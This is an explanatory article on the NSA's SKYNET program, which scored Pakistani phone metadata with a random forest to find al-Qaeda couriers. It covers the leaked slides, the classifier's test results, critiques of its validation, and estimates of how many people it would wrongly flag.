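# The NSA's SKYNET program: machine learning on Pakistani phone records to find al-Qaeda couriers

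## What SKYNET was and how it became public

SKYNET was a program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. It searched Pakistani phone records for people who moved and made calls like al-Qaeda couriers. The public learned of it on 8 May 2015, when The Intercept, an American news site, published two NSA slide decks from the files that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had given to journalists. One deck, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), has the subtitle "Courier Detection via Machine Learning" and reports an experiment. The other, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), has the subtitle "Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics" and covers the wider system: where the phone records came from, what searches analysts could run on them, and how they checked the results. The two decks, each twenty slides long, are almost the only direct evidence of the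 program.

People who have studied the slides disagree about them. The NSA analysts behind the courier deck thought their preliminary results put them "on the right track", but that much remained to be done. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the work bad science. Martin Robbins, a science writer at the Guardian, thought it was a reasonable experiment and that nobody had shown it had any link to killing. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* recounted that Ball gave his view to the technology site Ars Technica, and that Robbins was disputing both that article and one in The Intercept.

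### Phone records, selectors and couriers

SKYNET used metadata, which are records of who called whom, when, for how long and through which cell tower, but not of what the speakers said. Each record ties a phone to a tower at a given time, so a month of them shows roughly where the owner went. Analysts used these records to try to reconstruct each user's pattern of life, the intelligence term for a person's routine of movement, contacts and phone use.

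The NSA runs its searches on selectors, which are identifiers such as a phone number or the identity number on a SIM card. The courier deck describes a scan of about 55 million selectors, all those seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan. The analysts were looking for couriers, not for terrorists in general. A single selector produces many records, and a person with three SIM cards counts three times, but later accounts treated the figure as a count of records or people. The Intercept wrote of 55 million phone records. The Benton Institute's *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, a summary of the Ars Technica article, refers to 55 million people, each with a score for the likelihood of being a terrorist.

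NSA staff call a selector "tasked" once the agency has placed it under surveillance. The term means only that somebody at the agency wanted to watch the phone, not that its user is a confirmed courier.

In these documents, a courier is a person who carries messages by hand for al-Qaeda's senior leaders (AQSL in the slides). The leaders used couriers because they feared that phones and email would give them away, but the couriers often carried phones that could be tracked. The Intercept noted that the CIA used calling patterns to track one of Osama bin Laden's couriers and so identified bin Laden's hiding place in Pakistan, where US forces killed him in May 2011. An agency still hunting other al-Qaeda leaders could try to find them by tracking more couriers.

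### From bulk records to a list of suspects

The NSA received the records through a data flow code-named DEMONSPIT. The analytics deck describes it as a new flow of bulk call data records from Pakistan's major telecom providers. "Bulk" means that the records covered the providers' customers in general, not a list of suspects. As The Intercept pointed out, the slides omit how the NSA obtained the records. The wording, that they "are being acquired", is consistent with either cooperation or theft.

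A system called TUSKATTIRE then converted the records to the format the NSA used for all its other call data and forwarded them to several of the agency's computing clouds. One cloud passed selected records, which the NSA calls "promoted", to FASCIA, a large store of metadata. Another condensed the Pakistani data into summaries, under the name SORTINGLEAD, to support the SKYNET searches. The NSA also planned a "perishable" copy, which it would presumably delete after a while, for analysts to search with their own tools. A diagram in the deck separates access to all the DEMONSPIT data from access to the promoted part, so the full set seems to have stayed in a few systems while the records that looked interesting joined the NSA's main holdings.

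The searches started from what the agency already knew, or thought it knew. An early slide maps a rough courier route "as described by the targets", with days of the week beside the stops, which include Waziristan, on the Afghan border, and "probably" Faisalabad, in the Punjab. The analysts turned such descriptions into queries they could run on everybody's records. They asked who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, whom the traveller called on arrival, who else was in the area when he arrived, and who left shortly afterwards. In narrower queries, they looked for people who went to or from Peshawar every other Sunday and "somewhere else" every week, or for people who occasionally visited the town of Akora Khattak and also travelled between Peshawar and Lahore.

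Peshawar, Faisalabad and Lahore are among Pakistan's largest cities, and many traders, students and people visiting relatives make return trips between them. So the analysts combined the routes with warning signs: a phone that was hardly used or only received calls, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, and frequent powering down. They also checked whether the traveller was one or two "hops" from a suspect or a tasked selector, meaning he had been in contact with one directly or through one other person. None of these signs is incriminating by itself, since people also change SIM cards to get a cheaper tariff, and phones turn off when their batteries run out.

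One slide sets out the stock of automated analyses from which a search could draw:

| Group | Analyses listed |
|---|---|
| Travel patterns | places visited in a given period; regular or repeated visits to places of interest |
| Behaviour | low use and incoming calls only; excessive SIM or handset swapping; frequent powering down; courier machine learning models |
| Other enrichments | travel on particular days; fellow travellers; similar travel patterns; common contacts; visits to airports; other countries; overnight trips; permanent moves |

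The "courier machine learning models" are one entry in a list of more than a dozen. The courier deck describes this entry in detail, and nearly all the later argument concerns it. Most of the other entries are traits that an analyst could specify in advance. Each courier model is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples (here, the phones of known couriers and of other Pakistanis) and then scores new cases by how well they fit.

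A classifier's false alarm rate is the share of non-couriers it wrongly flags, and its miss rate is the share of real couriers it fails to flag. If it flags 2 out of 1,000 non-couriers and misses 3 out of 6 couriers, its false alarm rate is 0.2% and its miss rate is 50%. An analyst who sets a stricter cut-off gets fewer false alarms but misses more couriers.

The courier experiment also differed from the travel searches in that, as the NSA stressed, it used no "call chaining", which means working outwards from a known suspect through his contacts. The NSA wanted to find "different people using phones in similar ways". A courier who had never rung a known suspect could therefore still rank near the top, but so could somebody whose honest work took him along the same roads.

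Two sample reports in the analytics deck show what the travel searches produced. One concerns the Haqqani network, an Afghan militant group allied with the Taliban, so the NSA also used these tools on targets other than al-Qaeda's couriers. The other lists suspicious selectors seen travelling between Peshawar and Lahore in November 2011. Its columns include the phone number, the SIM identity, the string of places visited, the contacts and whether the selector was already tasked. One listed phone, for instance, had little use and showed only text messages and calls of zero duration. Conspirators can use unanswered calls as signals, but people also commonly use them to save phone credit.

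After the automated searches came what the NSA calls triage, in which analysts went through the results by hand. For this they had SMARTTRACKER, a tool for examining where a phone had been and when. The deck gives the procedure:

1. Examine the travel patterns for common routes and meeting places.
2. Run "cell soaks" on those meeting places for the time of the meeting, which appears to mean pulling up every phone that used the tower in that period.
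3. Check the resulting selectors for common contacts and for signs that people were sharing handsets.
4. Repeat the procedure with the selectors this turns up, and compare them with other known and suspected ones.

Analysts mainly looked for "meetings" and "sidekicks". A "meeting" occurred when another phone used the same cell as the possible courier, at the same time, at his destination. A "sidekick" was a second phone that made the whole journey with him. Either can arise by chance, because a cell in the middle of Lahore serves many phones at once and everybody on a bus travels together. The NSA's SMARTTRACKER partly addressed this problem with a "coincidence report", which counted how often phones coincided and at how many different locations. Phones that coincide at many locations are much less likely to be doing so by chance.

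A slide near the end of the deck assigns a "human in the loop" to analyse the travel reports and to "evaluate, add value, prioritize". This person was to check whether the selectors met consistently at the destination and whether the sidekick's phone had any calls on it. The slide is evidence that, at least at this stage, a machine did not turn phone records into verdicts on its own. It is weaker evidence about what followed, because the person was judging which leads deserved attention, and the deck ends before anyone acts on them.

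### Who took part, and when

On an early slide of the analytics deck, the NSA calls SKYNET a "collaborative cloud research effort" between five organisations in its signals intelligence, research and technology directorates. The office codes on the title slide of the courier deck fit that description. One is "R66F/JHU", and JHU is the usual abbreviation for Johns Hopkins University.

The analytics deck also names outside partners, including Harvard and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs for the US government. Privacy SOS's *MIT and Harvard worked with NSA on SKYNET project*, a post from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts, pointed this out soon after the leak and warned that the same technique would work on Americans' phone records. The slide gives only the partners' names, so it is unclear whether their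 researchers worked on the courier problem itself or on general methods for handling large data sets.

The courier deck is dated 5 June 2012. The analytics deck's date is less certain. It uses a sample of travel from November 2011, so it can't be older than that, and The Intercept described it as a 2012 presentation. Christopher Parsons, a former researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, dates it after 5 June 2012 in *NSA Summaries*, his catalogue of the Snowden documents. But the file he described has forty pages and ends with the courier experiments, so he probably had both decks in one document and took the date from the courier deck.

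Some accounts date the program years earlier. The ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), a catalogue entry for the analytics deck, dates the document to 8 January 2007, and the Ars Technica article suggested that development may have begun as early as that year. Both dates come from the marking "20070108", which is the date of the NSA's classification manual, number 1-52, not of the deck. Staff cited the manual on secret documents as the authority for keeping them secret.

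Other NSA papers show that the date in the marking is that of the agency's classification manual. The NSA's *Dataflow Diagrams* (2012), an April 2012 deck on an unrelated subject, has the same line, "Derived From: NSA/CSSM 1-52", with "Dated: 20070108" under it. When the NSA (2013) issued a new version of the manual, it stated that this replaced the one of 8 January 2007. An article from the agency's internal newsletter, published as The Intercept's *The New NSA Classification Manual* (2018), ran in February 2005, yet its footer cites the January 2007 manual, presumably because the newsletter's web pages updated their footers automatically. According to the article, staff were to count the 25 years until declassification from the date of the manual, not of the new document, which is why "20320108" also appears on NSA papers of this period. The marking therefore gives no reason to think that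 SKYNET existed in 2007, and nothing in either SKYNET deck points to work before late 2011.

### What remains unknown

Nobody outside the government knows whether the courier classifier ever went into routine use. The parts of SKYNET seem to have been at different stages. Pakistani call records had recently begun to arrive, and analysts had already produced travel reports from real data. The classifier had at least been tested on the full 55 million selectors, but its developers called the results preliminary. The analytics deck lists the classifier among its tools, which suggests that the NSA meant analysts to use it alongside the other searches, but this doesn't show that they did, or that anyone outside the research group relied on the scores.

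In 2015, the NSA declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about SKYNET and about what the agency did with information on the people it identified. SPYSCAPE, an espionage museum and website, later asked the NSA for an article titled *SKYNET* whether it still used the program or some variant of it, but the agency did not respond.

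## How the courier classifier worked and what the NSA's tests found

By June 2012, NSA analysts had a handful of selectors that they believed belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. They wanted to know whether these were enough to find others that "behave similarly," in the courier deck's words, among the 55 million in the pool. It made sense to compare habits instead of contacts, because two couriers who serve different leaders may never have spoken, but may travel and use their phones in much the same way if they do the same job under the same rules.

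### Turning phone records into features

The analysts first reduced each selector's records to 80 numbers, called features, each measuring one habit. One feature was the number of different cell towers (strictly, cells) a phone had used. By this measure, the couriers travelled more than typical Pakistani phone users. Another feature was the average number of incoming voice calls per day. The analysts plotted it with other features to show that combinations of habits picked out the couriers better than any single habit.

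The analysts also ran a clustering procedure on all 80 features. It joins the phones with the most similar habits into small groups, then joins those groups into larger ones, without using any information about which phones belong to couriers. The chart in the NSA deck shows seven courier phones and about two dozen from the general population. Four of the courier phones are labeled "Remote Comms" and three "Local Comms", which may refer to long-distance and local messengers. The four remote phones are side by side and two of the local ones are close by, but the third local phone is at the far end, among ordinary phones. The analysts' summary, that the groups "mostly stay together", is fair. Thirty-odd phones is a very small sample, but the result suggests that the features captured something couriers had in common.

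### Seven couriers and 100,000 strangers

To test a detector, the analysts needed couriers it had not already learned from. They had only seven pairs of phone number and SIM identity, so they used cross-validation, a standard way to make a small number of examples go further:

1. Set one of the seven pairs aside.
2. Build the detector from the other six.
3. Score the missing pair, and see how many random Pakistani selectors score higher.
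4. Put the pair back and repeat with the next one, until each has had its turn.

The seven selectors were linked to couriers and may have belonged to fewer than seven people, though Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* described them as "known terrorists".

For comparison, the analysts drew 100,000 selectors at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier. This was reasonable because even if the full pool contained 1,000 courier selectors, the sample would include only about two. If the detector flagged either one, it would count as a false alarm, making the results look slightly worse than they were.

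Plain accuracy would have been a useless measure. As Robbins's Guardian article (2016) pointed out, a program could classify everybody as innocent and be over 99.99% accurate. The analysts instead set each detector's cut-off so that it missed half of the couriers, then recorded its false alarm rate. A detector that assigned scores at random would have a false alarm rate of 50% at that setting. (Half of seven is not a whole number, so they presumably read the figure off a curve.)

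A miss rate of 50% is acceptable for finding new leads. The agency doesn't need to find every courier, but a list with thousands of wrong names for every right one would waste its analysts' time.

### The first attempt: distance from the average courier

The analysts' first detector averaged the six training couriers on every feature to get a profile of a typical courier, called a centroid, and scored other phones by how close they came to it. If, for example, the six had used 50 cells and received two calls a day on average, a phone with 48 cells and three calls a day would score high, and one with six cells and 12 calls a day would score low.

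With *x* for a phone's features and *c* for the couriers' averages, the most common measure of distance is

√[(x₁ − c₁)² + (x₂ − c₂)² + … + (x₈₀ − c₈₀)²]

Features with large numbers dominate this sum. A difference of 30 cells counts for far more than a difference of three calls, even if the number of calls is more informative. The usual remedy is to normalise the features by putting them on a similar scale. The analysts tried the centroid with both raw and normalised features, using either all the features or only those based on outgoing activity.

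In early experiments, the classifier had an equal error rate (the rate at the cut-off where false alarms and misses are equally common) of between 10% and 20%. The analysts then made the test harder by limiting the comparison group to phones seen in Pakistan but not outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. They also removed selectors belonging to the "Five Eyes", the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Against these phones, the NSA found performance "much worse". At a 50% miss rate, the false alarm rate was 20% with all the features and 43% with only the outgoing ones, which is hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

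The clustering chart suggests one reason for the failure. If remote and local couriers have different habits, their average may fall between the two groups and describe neither.

### The random forest

The analysts then tried a random forest, a method that the statistician Leo Breiman set out in a paper of 2001. It is built from decision trees, each of which is a series of yes-or-no questions that the program learns from examples. A small tree for finding couriers might look like this (the questions and numbers are invented):

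- Did the phone use more than 40 cells this month? If not, it is not a courier's.
- If it did, did it make fewer than two calls a day? If not, it is not a courier's.
- If it did, did nearly all those calls go to the same three numbers? If so, it is a courier's; otherwise it is not.

This tree correctly rejects a travelling salesman who makes 20 calls a day, but it wrongly flags a long-distance bus driver who calls only his wife, his brother and the depot. A tree that also tested how regular his trips were might not flag him.

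A random forest combines many different decision trees, so one tree's mistakes are less likely to decide the result. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) describes growing each tree from a random sample of the examples, drawn with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and about a third are left out. At every branch, the program considers only a small random selection of the features. Each tree then votes on every new case. If 83 out of 100 trees vote "courier", the phone scores 0.83, and the analyst decides how high a score must be to deserve attention.

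Breiman showed that a forest's accuracy depends on how good its individual trees are and how often they make the same mistakes. In a task of recognising letters of the alphabet, combining trees into a forest cut the error rate from about 20% to 3.5%. Breiman also thought the method was promising for problems with many features that each carry only a little information, which describes phone habits well.

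Unlike a centroid, a random forest can learn several separate profiles, because different branches can lead to the same classification. It also does not need normalised features, since each split in a tree compares one feature with one threshold.

In a test using the same seven pairs and only the outgoing features, the NSA reported a false alarm rate of 0.18% for the random forest at a 50% miss rate. Among 100,000 random selectors, that is 180 false alarms, compared with 20,000 for the better of the two centroids, a reduction by a factor of more than 100. Patrick Ball later questioned whether the test was sound.

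### More examples from intelligence reports

Seven examples are very few to learn from, so the analysts looked for more in Anchory, an NSA database of intelligence reports. According to MuckRock's *ANCHORY, the NSA's intelligence catalog database of the '90s*, it held reports from the CIA, the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency, as well as Reuters news stories. The analysts searched it for reports containing both "courier" and "S2I11", the code of the NSA's Al-Qa'ida Leadership and Target Pursuit Branch.

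It was sensible to look in this branch. An NSA newsletter article published in 2015 describes how NSA staff helped process a letter from Osama bin Laden, dated February 2007. The letter's journey from Pakistan to Iran revealed part of the route by which al-Qaeda's leaders communicated.

The analysts extracted the selectors from the reports, removed any that were not mobile numbers, and kept those whose travel looked "interesting" in SMARTTRACKER. These examples were less reliable than the original seven. A number in a report about a courier might belong to his brother or a shopkeeper he rang, and the analysts had to judge which travel was "interesting". The filter also favoured phones that moved the way the analysts expected couriers to move.

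With the extra examples, the false alarm rate fell from 0.18% to 0.008%. Robbins called this "a pretty good achievement".

The forest got slightly worse on another measure, mean reciprocal rank. Each courier, when left out, scores 1 if he ranks first in the list, 1/2 if he ranks second, 1/10 if he ranks tenth, and so on. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores, so higher is better. It fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14.

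The two results are compatible, because the false alarm rate at a 50% miss rate depends on the couriers ranked near the middle of the group, while mean reciprocal rank depends mostly on the few ranked near the top. In an invented example that fits both sets of published figures, the first forest ranks two of the seven couriers second and fifth, and the other five in the hundreds or lower. Its mean reciprocal rank is about (1/2 + 1/5) ÷ 7, or 1/10. The second forest ranks four couriers seventh, eighth, eighth and ninth in their separate tests, and the other three far down. Its mean is about 1/14, even though twice as many couriers make the top ten. The extra examples probably made the forest better at recognising couriers in general but a little worse at putting the most obvious ones at the very top.

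The top of the list matters because analysts have time to check only some of the names. The NSA's *Summary of DNR and DNI Co-Travel Analytics* (2012), a survey of the agency's tools for finding people who travel together, mentions that an analyst using one of them might examine the top 10 or the top 100 candidates, either of which would include a courier ranked ninth.

The full results are below. "Outgoing" means the detector used only features of outgoing activity, and a dash means the analysts gave no figure.

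| Examples learned from | Method | Features used | False alarms when half the couriers are missed | Mean reciprocal rank | Top 500: number already tasked | Top 100: number already tasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random guessing | None | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Known couriers | Centroid | All | 20% | 1/18,000 | – | – |
| Known couriers | Centroid | Outgoing | 43% | 1/27,000 | – | – |
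| Known couriers | Random forest | Outgoing | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Known couriers and selectors from reports | Random forest | Outgoing | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

The false alarm rates and mean reciprocal ranks come from the test with 100,000 random selectors, while the last two columns come from a much larger run.

### The run on all 55 million selectors

The analysts next scored the whole pool using MapReduce, which splits a large computation among many machines. They had no list of all the real couriers in Pakistan to check the results against, so they counted how many of the top-scoring selectors the NSA had already tasked. They reasoned that if the forest, working only from habits, kept picking out phones that other analysts had independently chosen to watch, it was probably finding a real pattern.

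The first forest put five tasked selectors in its top 500 and one in its top 100. The second put 21 in its top 500 and six in its top 100. The analysts expected random selection to put 0.64 in the top 500 and 0.13 in the top 100. Their headline figure, a "46x improvement over random performance", is the second forest's result for the top 100 divided by the chance figure (6 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 46). The first forest's "7x" is 1 ÷ 0.13, rounded down. For the top 500, the second forest did about 33 times better than chance.

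The second forest's results for the top 100 are more convincing than the first's. If each selector were an independent draw, a random list of 100 would include at least one tasked selector about one time in eight, so the first forest's single hit could easily have been luck. The second forest had six hits, and a random list would include six or more less than once in 100 million tries. Selectors are not fully independent, since one watched person may own several, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. The second forest was clearly finding phones of a kind that interested the NSA.

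It is less clear that the classifier was finding couriers. The chance figures allow a rough estimate of how many selectors in the pool the NSA had tasked. If a random 500 would contain 0.64 of them, they made up 0.128% of the pool, or about 70,000 of 55 million. The chance figure for the top 100 gives nearly the same total. The NSA did not publish this total, and the estimate assumes that the chance figures refer to the full pool; if they refer to a smaller set of active phones, the number would be lower. But 70,000 is far more than al-Qaeda's leaders could have needed for their couriers, so most of the selectors must have belonged to other people the agency wanted to watch, such as members of other militant groups. A tasked selector near the top of the list was therefore an encouraging result but not a confirmed courier.

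Part of the rise from five to 21 may also have come from counting the classifier's own training examples, which would make the result less impressive. The NSA had probably already tasked many of the selectors that the analysts took from intelligence reports, and a forest tends to give high scores to the examples it was trained on. The analysts did not state whether they removed these selectors before counting.

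Of the top 500 selectors, 479 were not tasked, meaning the NSA was not already monitoring them. The program was meant to find such selectors, since an agency gains little from finding phones it already watches. The analysts reported that they had "discovered many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns". Some may have belonged to unknown couriers and others to people who merely travelled like them, and the NSA could distinguish them only by investigating further. The highest-scoring selector that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist.

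The NSA had a similar difficulty with other tools. Four months later, in its survey of programs for finding fellow travellers, the NSA suggested that an independent organisation might compare the programs on the same data, for which the right answers were known.

The courier analysts concluded on their last slide that they were on the right track but had much left to do. Below that, they summarized their preliminary results, combining the second forest's best result, a false alarm rate of 0.008%, with the first forest's, a mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10. The analysts wrote only that the many tasked selectors near the top of the list were "hopefully indicative of the detector performing well 'in the wild'".

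## Patrick Ball's critique and the number of false positives

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, was the harshest technical critic in Ars Technica's February 2016 article on SKYNET. The group says truth commissions and international criminal tribunals have used its statistical work. Popular Science reported his objection that the NSA had very few "known terrorists" with which to train and test its model. He added that if the agency had tested the model on the same records it had learned from, its assessment of the fit was "completely bullshit". Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* quoted more of the remark, in which Ball said that the usual practice is to keep some records out of training and that the result is "ridiculously optimistic" without that step.

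SC Magazine dropped the "if" and repeated both phrases as though Ball had applied them to the program outright. He was milder in his messages to the magazine, saying that random forests were a good algorithm but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation inadequate. Those criticisms don't depend on the "if", and they have held up better than the remark that made the headlines.

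### Training and testing on the same records

The NSA did hold out each of the seven couriers in turn, training on the other six. Ball seems to have known this, since Popular Science attributes a description of the test to him, so his condition may have concerned the 100,000 random selectors. One slide in the NSA deck refers to 100,000 random selectors used in training, and the results table has a heading for "100k Test Selectors", but the analysts did not state whether these were the same sample.

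It matters because a random forest partly memorises its training examples. Take a trader whose phone habits look so much like a courier's that 60 out of 100 trees would vote "courier" if none of them had seen his phone before. If his phone was in the training sample, labelled as a non-courier, about 63 of the trees have seen it and nearly all of those will vote against. Only the other 37 judge it afresh, and 60% of them is 22 votes. His score drops from 0.60 to 0.22, a held-out courier with a score of 0.50 now ranks above him, and a false alarm disappears from the results. (The votes are invented, but the 63 and 37 follow from the way a forest samples its examples.)

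The centroid could not have benefited from a reused sample, because it learned only from the couriers. If the analysts did reuse the sample, that accounts for part of the fall in the false alarm rate from 20% to 0.18%. The run on all 55 million selectors is less vulnerable to this problem. At most one in 550 of those selectors had been in the training sample, so memorisation of the sample can't explain why so many tasked phones ranked near the top.

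The training and test data could also have overlapped in a different way. If two of the seven pairs belonged to the same courier, one was still in the training data while the analysts tested the other. The published scores are some evidence against this. A near-copy of a training example would probably have ranked first, and one first place among seven would have raised the mean reciprocal rank to at least 1/7. The NSA reported 1/9.9 and 1/14 for the two forests, so no courier ranked first in either test.

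### What seven examples can show

Ball's complaint about the number of examples is the stronger one. A miss rate of 50% means that the forest found three or four of the seven couriers. If it found three, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 10% to 82%. A detector that finds 10% of couriers would still find three or more of seven in about one test out of 40, and one that finds 80% would quite often find four or fewer.

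The false alarm rate looks more reliable because it was measured on 100,000 selectors. The rate of 0.008% means that eight of them scored above the cut-off. A true rate as low as 0.003% or as high as 0.016% could also have produced eight by chance. That is an error of about a factor of two in either direction, which is tolerable.

But the cut-off depended on the couriers. To miss half of the seven, the analysts had to set it near the middle courier's score, so the published false positive rate is close to the share of other people who scored higher than that one courier. Seven examples are enough to say with 95% confidence only that the median score of all couriers lies between the lowest and highest of the seven. The false positive rate for finding half of al-Qaeda's couriers could therefore have been far above 0.008%, or below it. Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise told SC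 Magazine more generally that with so little training data, the NSA risked "getting overly optimistic".

The seven couriers can't have been a random sample of those working in Pakistan, although all of this assumes they were. The NSA could only use couriers it had identified and whose phones it could follow. A courier who left his phone at home would never have been included. This is presumably part of what Ball meant by "unrepresentative", and collecting more examples in the same way would not fix the problem.

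### Agreement with earlier suspicions

The slides contain other reasons for caution. The analysts had filtered the extra selectors for "interesting" travel, which the classifier also measured. They trained the forest on these phones, ran it, and reported that many of the untasked selectors it found had interesting travel too. This expected result shows that the forest had learned what the analysts thought interesting, and it would have been the same if they had been wrong about how couriers travel.

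The filter distorts the false alarm rate less if the analysts still tested only on the original seven, whom other people had chosen, though the table does not make this explicit. In that case, the added examples did help the random forest separate those seven from everyone else.

The count of tasked selectors has a related weakness, because a high count shows that the classifier picked phones analysts already suspected. If analysts had chosen phones partly because the phones moved between Peshawar and the tribal areas, and the forest then favoured phones that did the same, the selections would match whether or not the owners were couriers.

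Ball's own group has found the same problem in predictive policing. According to Grossman (2017), in *The ghost in the machine*, the group's research shows that predictive policing finds patterns in police records, not in crime itself. Police record more crime where they patrol more, so a model trained on their records sends them back to the same places. SKYNET could have developed a similar feedback loop if the NSA had targeted the phones flagged by the random forest for surveillance and later counted them as successes, though the deck doesn't show that it did.

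The results from the forest trained on the seven couriers alone weaken the suspicion that some of these hits were training examples. That forest put only one tasked selector in its top 100. The NSA had surely tasked most of the seven, so several should have appeared there if the analysts had left them in the pool. The analysts probably removed the training examples, or scored records from a period when those phones were no longer active. If they did the same with the selectors from the reports, none of the 21 hits in the top 500 were training examples.

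### How many false alarms

A false alarm rate means little until one knows how many innocent phones it applies to. George Danezis, a professor of security at University College London, pointed out in remarks that Mic reported that a rate of 0.18% would still label thousands of innocent people in Pakistan as terrorists. The exact sum is simple:

- 0.18% of 55 million selectors is 99,000 false alarms.
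- 0.008% of 55 million selectors is 4,400 false alarms.

Popular Science gave only the larger number of false positives, which came from the random forest trained on the seven couriers alone. The forest trained with the added examples produces less than a twentieth as many.

To judge a list of flagged phones, one also needs its precision, the share of flagged selectors that really belong to couriers:

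precision = couriers flagged ÷ (couriers flagged + others flagged)

This depends on the number of couriers, which nobody outside al-Qaeda knew. The table covers two guesses, 1,000 and 100 courier selectors in the pool, assuming the forest finds half of them.

| False alarm rate | Courier selectors in the pool (assumed) | Couriers flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 1,000 | 500 | 99,000 | 0.5% |
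| 0.18% | 100 | 50 | 99,000 | 0.05% |
| 0.008% | 1,000 | 500 | 4,400 | 10% |
| 0.008% | 100 | 50 | 4,400 | 1% |

Even in the most favourable row, nine out of ten flagged phones do not belong to couriers. The guess of 1,000 is generous, since al-Qaeda's senior leaders were few and in hiding. The detection rate is also uncertain. If it lies between 10% and 82%, the precision in that row lies between about 2% and 16%.

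Robbins, who defended the experiment, put the number of people wrongly classified as couriers at about 15,000. He applied the same 0.008% rate to the whole population of Pakistan, then more than 180 million. The NSA scored only the 55 million selectors in its pool, so 4,400 is the better estimate of how many the classifier would have wrongly flagged.

Even the figure of 4,400 counts selectors rather than people. Some people would appear on the list more than once, while a family's shared phone would put several people under suspicion. The number of people could be somewhat lower or higher than 4,400, and the slides provide no way to convert one count to the other.

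### A ranked list for analysts

One reply is that nobody needed to act on all 4,900 selectors. The forest ranked them, so an analyst could start at the top and stop when the selectors no longer produced useful leads. SKYNET already included triage by NSA staff, and Treinen told SC Magazine that such an algorithm was more likely to be advisory, with human analysts making the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so".

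On this view, a precision of 10% is excellent. If 1,000 of the 55 million selectors belong to couriers, a random pick finds a courier one time in 55,000, and couriers are more than 5,000 times as common on the forest's list. Suppose an analyst then reviews the list and passes nine out of ten real couriers but only one in 20 of the other phones. Of the 500 couriers on the list, 450 remain, along with 220 other phones, and precision rises from 10% to 67%. If there are only 100 couriers in the pool, the same review raises precision from 1% to 17%.

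The reply is reasonable, but only if the review draws on evidence that the random forest has not already used. An analyst who finds a phone's repeated trips between Peshawar and Lahore suspicious has added little, because those trips may be why the phone was on the list. An informant's report or the content of a call would add much more.

There is also little evidence that the top of the list held many couriers. In the test with 100,000 strangers, at least one stranger outscored every courier. One in 100,000 corresponds to 550 in the full pool, so even a courier who came second in the test would probably have fallen just outside the top 500. Because this estimate rests on a single stranger, the true number ahead of him could be anywhere from about a dozen to about 3,000. The middle-ranked courier had eight strangers ahead of him, which corresponds to about 4,400 selectors in the full run.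 If Pakistan had hundreds of couriers, some would no doubt have outscored all seven in the test. Still, the test supports a claim about the top several thousand phones much better than one about the top hundred.

How much this matters depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Ball later asked Grossman, "what kind of error do we want the machine to make?" The NSA's analysts had chosen to miss couriers rather than flag strangers. A wrong name might take up an hour of their time, but the phone's owner also loses some privacy and may be put under surveillance for a long period. None of the NSA's error measures included these harms to the owner.

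### What the score measured

Even with better sampling, it would remain unclear whether the classifier could measure "courier" at all. In *Construct Validity in Automated Counterterrorism Analysis* (2025), the philosopher Adrian Yee raised this problem for counterterrorism models in general and distinguished three requirements. A model has construct legitimacy if the concept behind it is well enough defined and agreed on to be worth measuring. It has criterion validity if its results fit those of other sound measures. It has construct validity if it reliably tracks what it is meant to track.

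Yee mainly criticised the concept of a terrorist, arguing that whether an act counts as terrorism depends partly on the values of whoever is judging it, unlike a person's height, which can be measured. Agencies and scholars disagree about the definition, so a model reinforces the biases of the people who labelled its examples. Yee concluded that machine learning should at most identify particular individuals, not pick out possible terrorists from a general class.

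Part of this problem doesn't apply to SKYNET's courier model, because people who disagree about terrorism can still agree on whether somebody carried a letter for Osama bin Laden. It is less clear whether a driver who doesn't know what is in the parcel counts as a courier, or a cousin who delivers only one message. Robbins wondered whether "courier" was a clear-cut category or a fuzzy one that kept changing.

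The other two requirements are harder for SKYNET to meet. Counting tasked selectors was in effect a test of criterion validity, but it relied on the NSA's own earlier suspicions, which nobody had shown to be sound. As for construct validity, the forest tracked phone habits that seven selectors shared in one period. Yee warns of "validity drift", in which a model keeps measuring something after it has changed. Couriers had good reason to change their habits after one of them led the CIA to bin Laden, a year before the deck. If they did, a model trained on the old habits would flag only people who had no reason to change theirs.

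Yee's remarks on SKYNET's numbers are less reliable. Yee calls the 0.18% false alarm rate very high "considering that the base rate is also high", but the base rate, the share of couriers in the pool, was tiny. That is why such a small false alarm rate still produces so many false alarms.

Another objection is that such systems treat statistical difference as suspicious in itself. In *Governing others*, Aradau and Blanke (2017) argued that security agencies working with large data sets now look for anomalies, points that stand out from the rest of the data, more than for an enemy or a recognised kind of dangerous person. The "other" becomes whoever stands out. SKYNET is one of their cases.

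Taken literally, this only partly fits the courier classifier. The NSA wanted phones that resembled those of known couriers, and a phone could be very unusual without resembling them. But the random forest was trained to distinguish couriers from 100,000 random Pakistanis, most of whom travel little. The easiest way to tell the two groups apart may have been to pick out people who travel a lot along certain roads and make few calls, which is unusual but not criminal.

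The false alarms would then fall on a small part of the population. Suppose that nearly all 4,400 came from 50,000 phones whose owners regularly worked along those roads. Each owner would have had about a 9% chance of being flagged, and almost everybody else in Pakistan would have had none. The 0.008% rate is an average over both groups. To find out how often the forest wrongly flagged frequent travellers, the NSA would have had to test it on lorry drivers, traders, aid workers and reporters who used the same routes, and the deck contains no such test.

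## Ahmad Zaidan, Hayden's remark and whether the scores led to killing

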